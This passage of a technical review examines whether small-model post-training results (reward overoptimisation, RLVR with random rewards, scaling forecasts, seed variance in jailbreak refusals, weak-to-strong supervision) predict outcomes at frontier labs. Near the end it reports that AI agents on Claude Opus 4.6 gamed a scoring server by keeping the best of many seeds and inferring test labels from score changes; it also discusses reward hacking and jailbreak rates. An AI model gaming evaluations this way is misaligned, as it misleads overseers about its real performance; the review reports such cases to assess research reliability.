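|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Smaller | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | Larger | 0.16 | 9.8 | 1.56 |
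| Reinforcement learning | Smaller | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | Larger | 0.32 | 70 | 2.68 |

With both reward models, the score rises and then falls, but under reinforcement learning the peak moves from 20 with the smaller model to 70 with the larger one, because b appears inside an exponential. A team that used the larger reward model but stopped at 20, the peak for the smaller one, would score 2.33 and miss some of the available gain. A team that trained to 70 with the smaller one would drop to 1.26. An academic estimate of the point where RLHF starts to do harm can therefore be far off for a lab with a slightly better reward model.

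Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 6, and then found that it held for up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10. They excluded two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because these performed close to chance and did not fit the trend seen in larger ones. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to get past this point, which, according to a footnote, contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of the set-up.

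The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from, but not the gap between those labels and what people want, an omission that Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers with broken links. A gold model trained on their choices would reward invented links, so its score could keep rising while the answers got worse. The gold labels also lack the disagreement found among human raters, and the gold model and the proxies share an architecture, so they may make the same mistakes. These limitations probably make overoptimisation look milder than it is with human raters.

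However, the experiment uses one fixed reward model, while labs such as Anthropic and Meta collected new comparisons as their models changed. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds covering the same total distance d, each with a fresh reward model, would give a final score b d log k higher than one round would give. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up. In the example with the smaller reward model, using two rounds instead of one would add 1.24 to the peak score of 1.79. They did not test this and expect it to fail for large k, but the calculation suggests that a lab with fresh data can train further than a one-round academic experiment indicates.

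*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. A simple quadratic in d fits about as well, so these data give little reason to prefer the formula. The same rise and fall still occurs without PPO or a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, as well as on the KL divergence, K. Their theory puts the limit at roughly

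gain ≤ s √( 2 min( K, log(pM) ) )

where s is the spread of true quality among answers and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The square-root pattern explained between 97 and 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

This formula gives a rough estimate of what a lab gains from having more data. Meta collected 35 times as many comparisons for Llama 2 as NVIDIA's open dataset contains. If data is the limiting factor and p is 1, the larger dataset raises the attainable gain by only 16 per cent. If p is 0.001, meaning that a comparison for one prompt gives little information about most others, the increase is 40 per cent. Nobody knows p for a real pipeline, and the formula ignores differences in the quality and age of the data. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the model's answers, not full reinforcement learning runs.

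### The alignment tax reverses with size

Overoptimisation looked similar across the sizes tested, but the effect of RLHF on general ability varied with model size. Bai and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and compared their average accuracy before and after RLHF on seven public tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. Without worked examples in the prompt, small models got worse, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved. With worked examples, the two largest models did about as well as before. They also improved on TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with size.

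Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers may not adopt an alignment technique that substantially reduces performance. Someone who had seen only the small models' results might therefore have concluded that AI companies had a strong incentive to avoid RLHF, even though it improved the larger models' performance. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to this kind of mistake.

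Part of the tax may come from mismatched data rather than model size. Almost all of Anthropic's preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so a much smaller model's answers differed from the text the reward models were trained on. Some of the small models' runs also became unstable. Academic groups that train small models on HH-RLHF have the same mismatch and could mistake its effects for a property of RLHF or of small models.

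InstructGPT's largest version was bigger than Anthropic's largest model, yet OpenAI still mixed pretraining text into its reinforcement learning to limit the drop in its scores on public tests. The two companies' results do not contradict each other, because they used different tests, data and training stages, but they rule out a general parameter threshold above which RLHF stops reducing performance.

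*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that the benefits of milder interventions grow with model size and do not reduce large models' performance. This supports the trend but does not independently confirm it, because many of the same people at Anthropic worked on both papers.

### Larger models gain less from RLHF

Bai and colleagues also plotted the reward model's score against the square root of the KL divergence and found that models of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines. They suggested that if this held in general, a developer could measure the slope on a small model and use it, with a large model's starting score, to predict the large model's score after training.

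However, this predicts the reward model's score, not true quality. In the gold-model experiment, Gao and colleagues compared trained models of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, but the larger model started higher and gained less.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found the same pattern over a wider range and on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained GLM models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF on mathematics, coding and science tests fell from 4.4 per cent for the smallest model to 1.9 per cent for the largest. A forecast for the largest model based on the smallest model's gain would have been more than double the actual gain.

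One possible reason is that a reward model gives less useful feedback to a model larger than itself. This cannot be the full explanation, because the gains also shrank even when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward models add noise to training. Larger models also start with higher scores, which leaves fewer questions to improve on.

They also varied the reward model, the algorithm and the number of responses per prompt while training the 9-billion-parameter model. It averaged 50.7 per cent on five tests before reinforcement learning.

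| Reward model | Algorithm | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | PPO | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | GRPO | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | PPO | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32 billion parameters | GRPO | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model helped in every row, but by less than a point when the model being trained generated 16 responses. On AlignBench, a test of chat quality, the smaller reward model gave better results, possibly because the larger one learned the noise in human preferences. PPO and GRPO scores never differed by more than 0.3 points, too little to rank the two methods. During training the reward kept rising, while scores in mathematics and coding levelled off early.

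Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less well than pretraining. That was a fair description of training with learned reward models, but it would have been a poor forecast for reinforcement learning in general. Within about a month of the paper, DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which made large gains using rewards computed by programs. Hou and colleagues' experiments covered models of up to 200 billion parameters but did not capture the effect of changing the source of the reward.

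### Reward-model accuracy and results after training

Open groups often choose a reward model by its score on a public test, which takes far less compute than training a model with each candidate. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works. Their test has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They evaluated more than 100 reward models, including some they had trained themselves.

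A reward model's accuracy on this test correlated strongly with its results in best-of-n sampling, but the paper calls the score only a helpful signal for PPO. One reason for the difference is that best-of-n sampling chooses among answers the language model already gives, while PPO trains the model to give whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including ones unlike any in the test.

Performance after PPO could also drop significantly when the reward model and the model being trained came from different lineages, even if the reward model had a high score. A lab can build its reward model from its own base model, but an open group that downloads the top reward model from a leaderboard may get one from a different lineage and could then wrongly blame PPO for the poor result.

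The relation between reward-model accuracy and RLHF results can also change as reward models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. A benchmark that separates bad reward models from decent ones may therefore be useless for choosing among the good ones a frontier lab would have.

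Malik and colleagues also found that training a reward model for more than one pass through the data can help, contrary to accepted practice. The overfitting that OpenAI saw after one pass with InstructGPT's reward model therefore does not happen with every reward model.

### Forecasting a long reinforcement learning run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make reinforcement learning predictable. Their experiments, done at Meta, took more than 400,000 GPU hours, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used for R1, and on newer chips. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with rewards from programs, so their results concern RLVR and not preference training. They measured progress by the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

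R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R₀ is the initial pass rate, C is the compute used so far, and A is the pass rate's limit as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, excluding the unstable early phase, and predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Three repeated runs at a smaller scale gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU hours matched the run up to 45,000 hours.

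Even with good data from 50,000 GPU hours, choosing the wrong formula for the curve could produce a badly wrong forecast. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74.

The curve also shows why the ranking of two methods can change with compute. In an invented example, both methods start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have a B of 1.5. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.52 and a C_mid of 1,000 hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.61 and a C_mid of 3,000 hours. After 2,000 hours the fast method leads by 0.44 to 0.34, but after 16,000 hours the slow method leads by 0.58 to 0.52. A university that could pay for only 2,000 hours would therefore recommend the fast method, even though the slow one would be better for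 a lab that can run 16,000 hours.

Khatri and colleagues observed such reversals. Small batches did better at first, but large ones overtook them and reached a higher ceiling. Raising the output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved the final results. Small-batch runs also stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so benchmark scores can be hard to predict even from an accurate forecast of the training curve.

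Other comparisons held only for the set-up in which the team made them. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the initial set-up, but made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model in the final recipe. Early in the project, the loss function from *DAPO* had a much lower ceiling than two newer ones. In the final recipe, it reached about the same ceiling as the newer loss the team had chosen, though less efficiently.

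### How far researchers have tested the forecasts

The forecast from 50,000 GPU hours to 100,000 is impressive, but it was made within a single run, with the same model, data and recipe, so it doesn't test whether a small experiment can predict a large one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, notes that most earlier studies had not checked their predictions.

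*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar test on different models. It extended two reinforcement learning runs to nearly twice the compute used for fitting. The run on mathematics kept improving in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but the run on mathematics and code levelled off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. Over the fitted range, the straight line and a curve that levels off had been almost indistinguishable, so the early data were not enough to choose between them. The reliability of forecasts also varied by subject.

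Predicting across model sizes is harder. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law that predicts the reward after reinforcement learning from the model's size, its pretraining data and the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The starting reward depends largely on how well the base model predicts text. The rate at which the reward then rises is much noisier, and the paper lists optimiser settings, training data and reward models among the possible causes. Closed labs do not publish these details, and the rate of improvement is what researchers studying post-training most want to know.

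Forecasts can be much more precise in pretraining. *Skaling* (2026) predicted the results of 112 expensive pretraining runs from cheaper ones with an average error of 0.60 per cent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, found that trends in training loss from very small models held across one order of magnitude, but that small sampling errors grew large when the trends were extrapolated further.

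| Forecast | Range used for fitting | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score under best-of-n (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 1,000 answers | Up to 60,000 answers | Curve held |
| Pass rate, 8-billion-parameter model (Khatri and colleagues) | 50,000 GPU hours | 100,000 GPU hours | Ceiling of 0.645 predicted, about 0.65 observed |
| Pass rate, mixture-of-experts model (Khatri and colleagues) | 16,000 GPU hours | 45,000 GPU hours | Curve held |
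| Test scores in two runs (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) | About half the final compute | Nearly twice the fitted compute | Straight line held for one run, failed for the other |
| Pretraining, for contrast (*Skaling*) | Cheaper runs | 112 expensive runs | Average error of 0.60% |

### The distance to frontier models

Frontier labs work well outside most of these ranges. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in *Does RLHF Scale?*, 8 times as many as Anthropic's largest in 2022, and 68 times as many as the larger model that OpenAI trained against its proxies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their current models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3, both of which are old models by 2026. If a lab's run is ten times as long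 as their longest, a forecast based on the first 50,000 hours has to extrapolate to 20 times that length. The tested forecasts extrapolated to two or three times the length of their data.

Many university experiments are even smaller. Khatri and colleagues usually start fitting at about 1,500 GPU hours, because early progress often departs from the later curve. A run of 1,000 GPU hours would end before that point.

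When an effect has appeared at every model size tested, size alone gives little reason to doubt that it occurs in larger models. Overoptimisation occurred with reward models from 3 million to 52 billion parameters, so there is good reason to expect it in a larger pipeline that trains long enough against a fixed reward model. An effect's absence in small models is much weaker evidence that it is absent in larger ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

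The trend across model sizes is more informative about whether an effect is positive or negative than the result at any one size. A loss that shrinks steadily as models grow, as the alignment tax did at Anthropic, may become a gain in a larger model. An effect that keeps its sign and grows stronger over several sizes is safer to extrapolate. An academic study that tests only one 7-billion-parameter model cannot distinguish these cases, however many times it repeats the experiment.

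Even with the same model, the ranking of methods can change with the length of training. Comparing estimated performance ceilings is therefore better than comparing scores at the end of a short run. However, Khatri and colleagues treat two ceilings that differ by less than 0.02 as tied, and a change elsewhere in the recipe can remove a larger difference.

A claim about the size of an effect needs a forecast for the particular pipeline. The teams that forecast successfully could measure the first part of the run they were predicting. Outsiders have no such measurements for Claude or ChatGPT, and the GLM results show that a number copied from a smaller model can be wrong by a factor of two, even within one company's family of models.

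## Audits of how reliable open results are

Forecasting from small models to large ones assumes that the small-model results are sound. If a result disappears when tested on another open model, it is weak evidence about closed models. Since 2025, several groups have checked small-model results by changing things that should make little difference, such as the model family, prompt wording or random seed.

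### Random rewards on Qwen and other models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer. One reward was given at random, as if by coin toss. Another went only to answers that matched a wrong solution, and a third to any answer that put its result in a box, as maths datasets usually require. They tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4 per cent before training.

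| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The right format | 13.8 |

A group that had tested only the correct reward would have credited it with the full 29.1-point gain. Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, so if the effects simply add up, using the right answers contributed only 7.7. A 15-point gain from a new reward on this model and test would therefore be smaller than the gain from random rewards.

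Random rewards were much less effective on other model families. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in training. According to the review, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 per cent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only 3.8 per cent. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

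Contamination explains where the right answers could have come from, but not why training on random rewards would bring them out. *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao's team, proposes that clipping is responsible. Clipping is the limit in PPO and GRPO on how much an update can change a token's probability, and it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Once an unlikely token reaches the limit, a reward that happens to be high no longer raises its probability, but one that happens to be low still lowers it. The effects of random rewards would otherwise cancel out, but with clipping, unlikely tokens become less likely on average and the model's existing behaviours grow stronger. For Qwen2.5-Math, these behaviours include reasoning in the style of computer code, and could include recalling memorised solutions.

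The review lists a third explanation, which is that strong models of any family can improve under random rewards. The research behind it found that the clipping bias was too small to provide a signal and that some models other than Qwen also improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another study, in which random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers a mechanistic account of the memorisation explanation, in which RLVR activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

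These studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the question remains open. Contamination has the most direct evidence, because the gains shrink on problems the model is unlikely to have seen. It is also the hardest explanation for outsiders to check in a closed model, since they cannot search its training data for the test problems.

Model families also differ in how readily they exploit a flawed reward. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted doing so even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A group might therefore judge the same flaw harmless or harmful depending on which of the two families it used, and neither result would establish what Claude does with that flaw.

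### Prompts, baselines and 30-question tests

The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later post by Shao's team, describes a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default prompt. If this means percentage points, as in the paper's abstract, changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Some apparent gains in reasoning may therefore come from the model responding better to a prompt that suited it badly.

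Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to the paper. They use scores that other evaluators obtained with standard, simple prompts. Alibaba's own evaluation includes a few worked examples in the prompt, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) includes none. Chandak and colleagues concede that giving examples to only one model is not entirely fair. But they argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat any score the original model can reach without that training.

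The measured gains also changed between versions of the paper by Shao and colleagues. The gain from the format reward is 16.4 points in the abstract that Chandak and colleagues quote, but 13.8 points in the June 2025 version. The main conclusion still holds despite this 2.6-point difference, but many claimed improvements in this field are no larger than that.

Small tests add an error of their own. A year's AIME has 30 questions. If a model has a 50 per cent chance on each and gets one attempt, the standard error of its score is

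√( 0.5 × 0.5 / 30 ) = 0.091

or 9.1 percentage points. By chance alone, its score will usually fall anywhere between about 32 and 68 per cent. When two such models each take the test once, the standard error of the difference is 12.9 points, so a lead of ten points means little. For a lead of five points to stand out at the usual 95 per cent level, the test would need about 770 questions.

Averaging 32 attempts at each question, as Amazon did for *Rufus-Air*, reduces the 9.1 points to 1.6. This average doesn't capture the variation between training runs, which researchers can measure only by repeating the training.

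Careful groups now average results over several seeds when they have enough compute. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Qwen3 models into smaller ones. They averaged three seeds for the student with 4 billion parameters, but ran the students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion only once per teacher. The smallest student learned best from a 14-billion-parameter teacher, and the other two from an 8-billion-parameter one. This could be a real difference between the students or the result of chance, since the smallest student had only one run per teacher.

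### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Even a gain that holds up across seeds can mean two things. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may have made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve now and then. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a question with probability s on each attempt, then

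pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two questions. The base model solves the first 30 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent. After training, the model solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per question | Base model (%) | Trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 4 | 42 | 50 |
| 16 | 64 | 50 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 50 |

The trained model is far better when it gets only one attempt at a problem, but it can solve fewer problems than the base model when both get many attempts. Studies such as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) take results like this as evidence that RLVR mostly draws on abilities the base model already has. Liu and colleagues (2025) replied with ProRL, a much longer form of reinforcement learning that periodically resets the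 reference model in the KL penalty. They argued that the pattern appears only in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that RLVR can teach the model a good deal in other fields.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's own models question by question. They gave each model up to 16,384 attempts at a question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The second version of ProRL and its starting model solved 2,388 of the same questions. ProRL also solved 48 that the starting model did not, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model did.

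Testing the same model twice would also produce some gains and losses, but in roughly equal numbers, so chance cannot explain a ratio of 3.6 losses to every gain. Losses also exceeded gains in the other trained models, though often by a small margin. One model with 14 billion parameters gained 16 questions and lost 23.

ProRL did produce real gains. On a hard graph-colouring task, it got 96 per cent of questions right at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, although both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, it was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu's argument that RLVR adds more where the base model has had less training.

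Pass@k is a weaker measure at such high numbers of attempts because random guesses can succeed. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 99.97 per cent chance of getting a given question right at least once in 8,192 attempts. ProRL's starting model scored 93.3 per cent on AIME 2024 with that many attempts, and the first version of ProRL scored 83.3 per cent. The difference is three questions, and the starting model may have answered some of them correctly by luck. The puzzle and coding tasks are better evidence because guessing rarely works on them.

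The model may also still be able to answer a question in the "lost" column. If a model fails 4,096 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 0.07 per cent, but it need not be zero. The difference between a very small chance and zero hardly matters to a user who asks once, but it matters a lot to someone who plans to train the model further, because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer that the model produces.

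Wu and colleagues also compared SFT with the reinforcement learning recipe from *DAPO*, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same data. SFT kept or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six tests, while the *DAPO* recipe narrowed it on four. On one of them, a set of science and maths problems called Minerva, the reinforcement learning model scored higher than the SFT model with one attempt per problem (40.8 per cent to 36.0) but lower with 256 (55.2 to 66.9).

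The evidence in this dispute comes from a few thousand questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters. It shows that RLVR can add some solutions and lose others. These models consistently lost more solutions than they gained, and most had already learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning under study. A lab that alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on fresh data, as DeepSeek did for R1, may replace the lost solutions.

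### Identical recipes, different refusals

Chance affects a model's refusals as well as its mathematics results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, which the Allen Institute had pretrained, one for each combination of 25 datasets and three random seeds. They put each model through the SFT and DPO stages of Tülu 3 twice, with different seeds, producing 150 models. They then sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

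Two models from the same pretraining run largely agreed on which prompts worked, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different data. When one run was repeated with its original seed, the correlation was still only 0.844, because the seed does not control small variations in GPU arithmetic. Two such runs had different weights after the first training step.

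Rankings from a single model are fragile. The same type of attack worked best on both models in 67 per cent of pairs that differed only in the post-training seed, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from different pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues also compared how often models trained on two datasets gave in to attacks. Comparisons that used one model per dataset contradicted those that used all the models 23.4 per cent of the time.

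The post-training seed has a smaller effect on which prompts work, but it can shift the overall refusal rate. In a separate check, Chang and colleagues ran DPO three times on one SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute, changing only the order of the training examples between runs.

| Test | Refusals in the three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K (harmless prompts) | 37.3, 29.7, 30.9 |
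| WildJailbreak | 52.9, 46.6, 48.1 |
| StrongREJECT | 91.2, 88.3, 89.9 |

A group with only the first two of these runs could have presented the difference between them on OR-Bench as evidence that a method cuts unnecessary refusals by a fifth.

The method of measurement matters even more for the size of an effect. In the main experiment, the AI judge's labels gave an average rate of failed refusals of 52.8 per cent. Two of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand, and the corrected estimate was 27.8 per cent. The finding about pretraining runs held up under the same check, so the judge's errors affected the estimated size of the effect much more than its direction.

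All of these models are far smaller than Claude or ChatGPT, and nobody has run the same experiment at that scale. Still, if a particular weakness in one model is often missing from another trained with the same recipe, there is little reason to expect it in a different company's model. It is safer to infer that the other company's model is vulnerable to strong attacks in general, because the strongest attacks tended to succeed against all the models tested.

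### Details missing from a fully open release

Chang's team could run these checks because the Allen Institute publishes its data, code and checkpoints. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, relied on the same openness to test whether one can tell from a model which documents it has learned from. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of the training that OLMo 2 1B received before post-training, replaced 0.135 per cent of the text with chosen documents, and used the institute's own run as the control. They then put both models through the full post-training recipe, after which 89 per cent of the documents' average effect remained.

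Both groups nevertheless found gaps in the release. Chang and colleagues initially started from the weights named in the model card. Their finished model's refusal pattern correlated at 0.811 with that of the institute's DPO model, while two of their own runs with different seeds correlated with each other at 0.933. They compared the weights directly and worked out that the institute had started from another branch of the same repository. The correlation with the institute's model rose to 0.949 when they started from that branch.

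Banaei and colleagues report that the institute's logged SFT run started from a checkpoint that is not public. It may be a copy of the branch that Chang's team identified, but the log alone is not enough to confirm or rule this out. The released code also averages the SFT loss over tokens by default, whereas the institute's run summed it. Banaei and colleagues averaged the loss for both of their models, which makes the comparison between the two fair but departs from the original recipe.

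The reinforcement learning stages are even harder to reconstruct, because the institute has not published their logged settings or the exact code version. Its experiment names list learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the published commands set 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the names are right, a group that follows the commands uses a learning rate 29 to 44 per cent too low.

It is also hard to decide when a replication has succeeded. Chang and colleagues committed in advance to stop and investigate if their refusal rate on any of seven tests differed from the institute's by more than 3 points. It differed by 5.2 points on WildJailbreak, and they report that they went ahead with the main experiment anyway. A follow-up showed that their own DPO runs with different seeds differed by up to 6.3 points on that test, so the 3-point limit would have rejected some faithful copies. Setting a sensible limit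 requires repeated runs of the original to measure how much its results vary.

### What a sound open study now needs

An open study meant to support a claim about closed labs should test its method on several model families, including at most one from Qwen. If it tests mathematics, it should use problems newer than the models and include a run with random rewards to show how much of the gain does not depend on rewarding correct answers. Researchers should give the untrained model the best prompt they can find and put equal effort into tuning each competing method.

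The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the claimed effect. The three OR-Bench results above have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but if it is about right, a 5-point difference between two methods would take about six runs of each to distinguish from chance.

Testing two methods on three model families with six seeds each takes 36 training runs. Chang's team needed roughly 30 GPU hours for the SFT and DPO of a 1-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the 36 runs would take about 1,100 GPU hours, which many universities can afford. If each run included an SFT stage as large as Amazon's for *Rufus-Air*, they would take nearly 6 million GPU hours, about twice what DeepSeek used for all of V3's training. Results from the open recipes closest in scale to a lab's are therefore the most likely to come from a single run.

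## Tests of small-model results inside larger training pipelines

Repeating a small experiment with more seeds and other model families shows whether its result is sound, but not whether it would hold in a company's own training. Finding that out requires trying the method, or looking for the effect, in that training, and companies rarely publish such attempts. The available cases differ in how much of a real pipeline they involve, and one prominent result only appears to be a transfer from small models.

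### A method for weak labels on Claude Sonnet 4

The most direct test is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. In it, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to label which of two chat answers was better, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on those labels. Much of the data came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections, so the task resembles training a reward model on poor labels.

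The study measures success as performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score, S is the student's score after learning from the teacher, and C is the same student's score after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student could reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 means the student reaches 64.6 per cent, and a PGR of 0.97 means it reaches 79.4 per cent.

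Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 at best. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing new methods, and reached 0.97. That figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the highest-scoring one. Others worked out individual test labels by changing one answer and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the team disqualified the hacks it detected. Wen and colleagues concede, however, that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

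The results on new tasks are more informative. The team tested the best method on mathematics and code, adjusting its settings but not its components. The second-best method worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.75, but made results worse on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much less accurate on code.

| Method | Model and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
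| Best method | Qwen3-4B, chat preferences | PGR 0.97 |
| Best method | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | PGR 0.94 |
| Best method | Qwen3-4B, code | PGR 0.47 |
| Label correction | Qwen3-4B, chat preferences | PGR 0.78 |
| Label correction | Claude Sonnet 4, chat helpfulness | +0.5 points, within noise |

The last two rows concern a different method. According to Anthropic's summary, the company tried the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4. But the method named in the technical post had scored 0.78, and nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

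The method Anthropic took to production corrects the weak teacher's labels before training on them. It prompts the strong model to pick the better of two answers, using several wordings and both answer orders, and records how strongly the model favours one. It then estimates how often the teacher errs on pairs of that kind and uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's preference. The student trains on the corrected labels, its predictions help correct them again, and the cycle runs twice.

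In an invented example, the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and prefers answer A. If the strong model gives answer B an 80 per cent chance of being better, the probability that A is better is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.37

and the label switches to B. If the strong model gives B only 55 per cent, the same calculation yields 0.66, and the teacher's label stands. A strong model without clear preferences therefore cannot correct its teacher.

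According to Wen and colleagues, the problem with Claude Sonnet 4 was that the base model's preferences on Anthropic's production comparisons were too weak to be much use for correcting labels. They suspect they asked the model in the wrong way, because they only tried forcing it to choose between the single tokens A and B. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. They also think the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets the agents were working with when they found them.

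One null result for one method is weak evidence about small-model research in general. The model, the preference data and the training software all changed at once. The half-point gain was within the noise, so the true effect could be zero or small. Wen and colleagues do not report how much Sonnet 4 could have gained from perfect labels, so readers cannot convert the half point into a PGR and compare it with 0.78. Their explanation is plausible, because the second-best method failed on code for a similar reason, but they did not test it by asking for preferences in another way.

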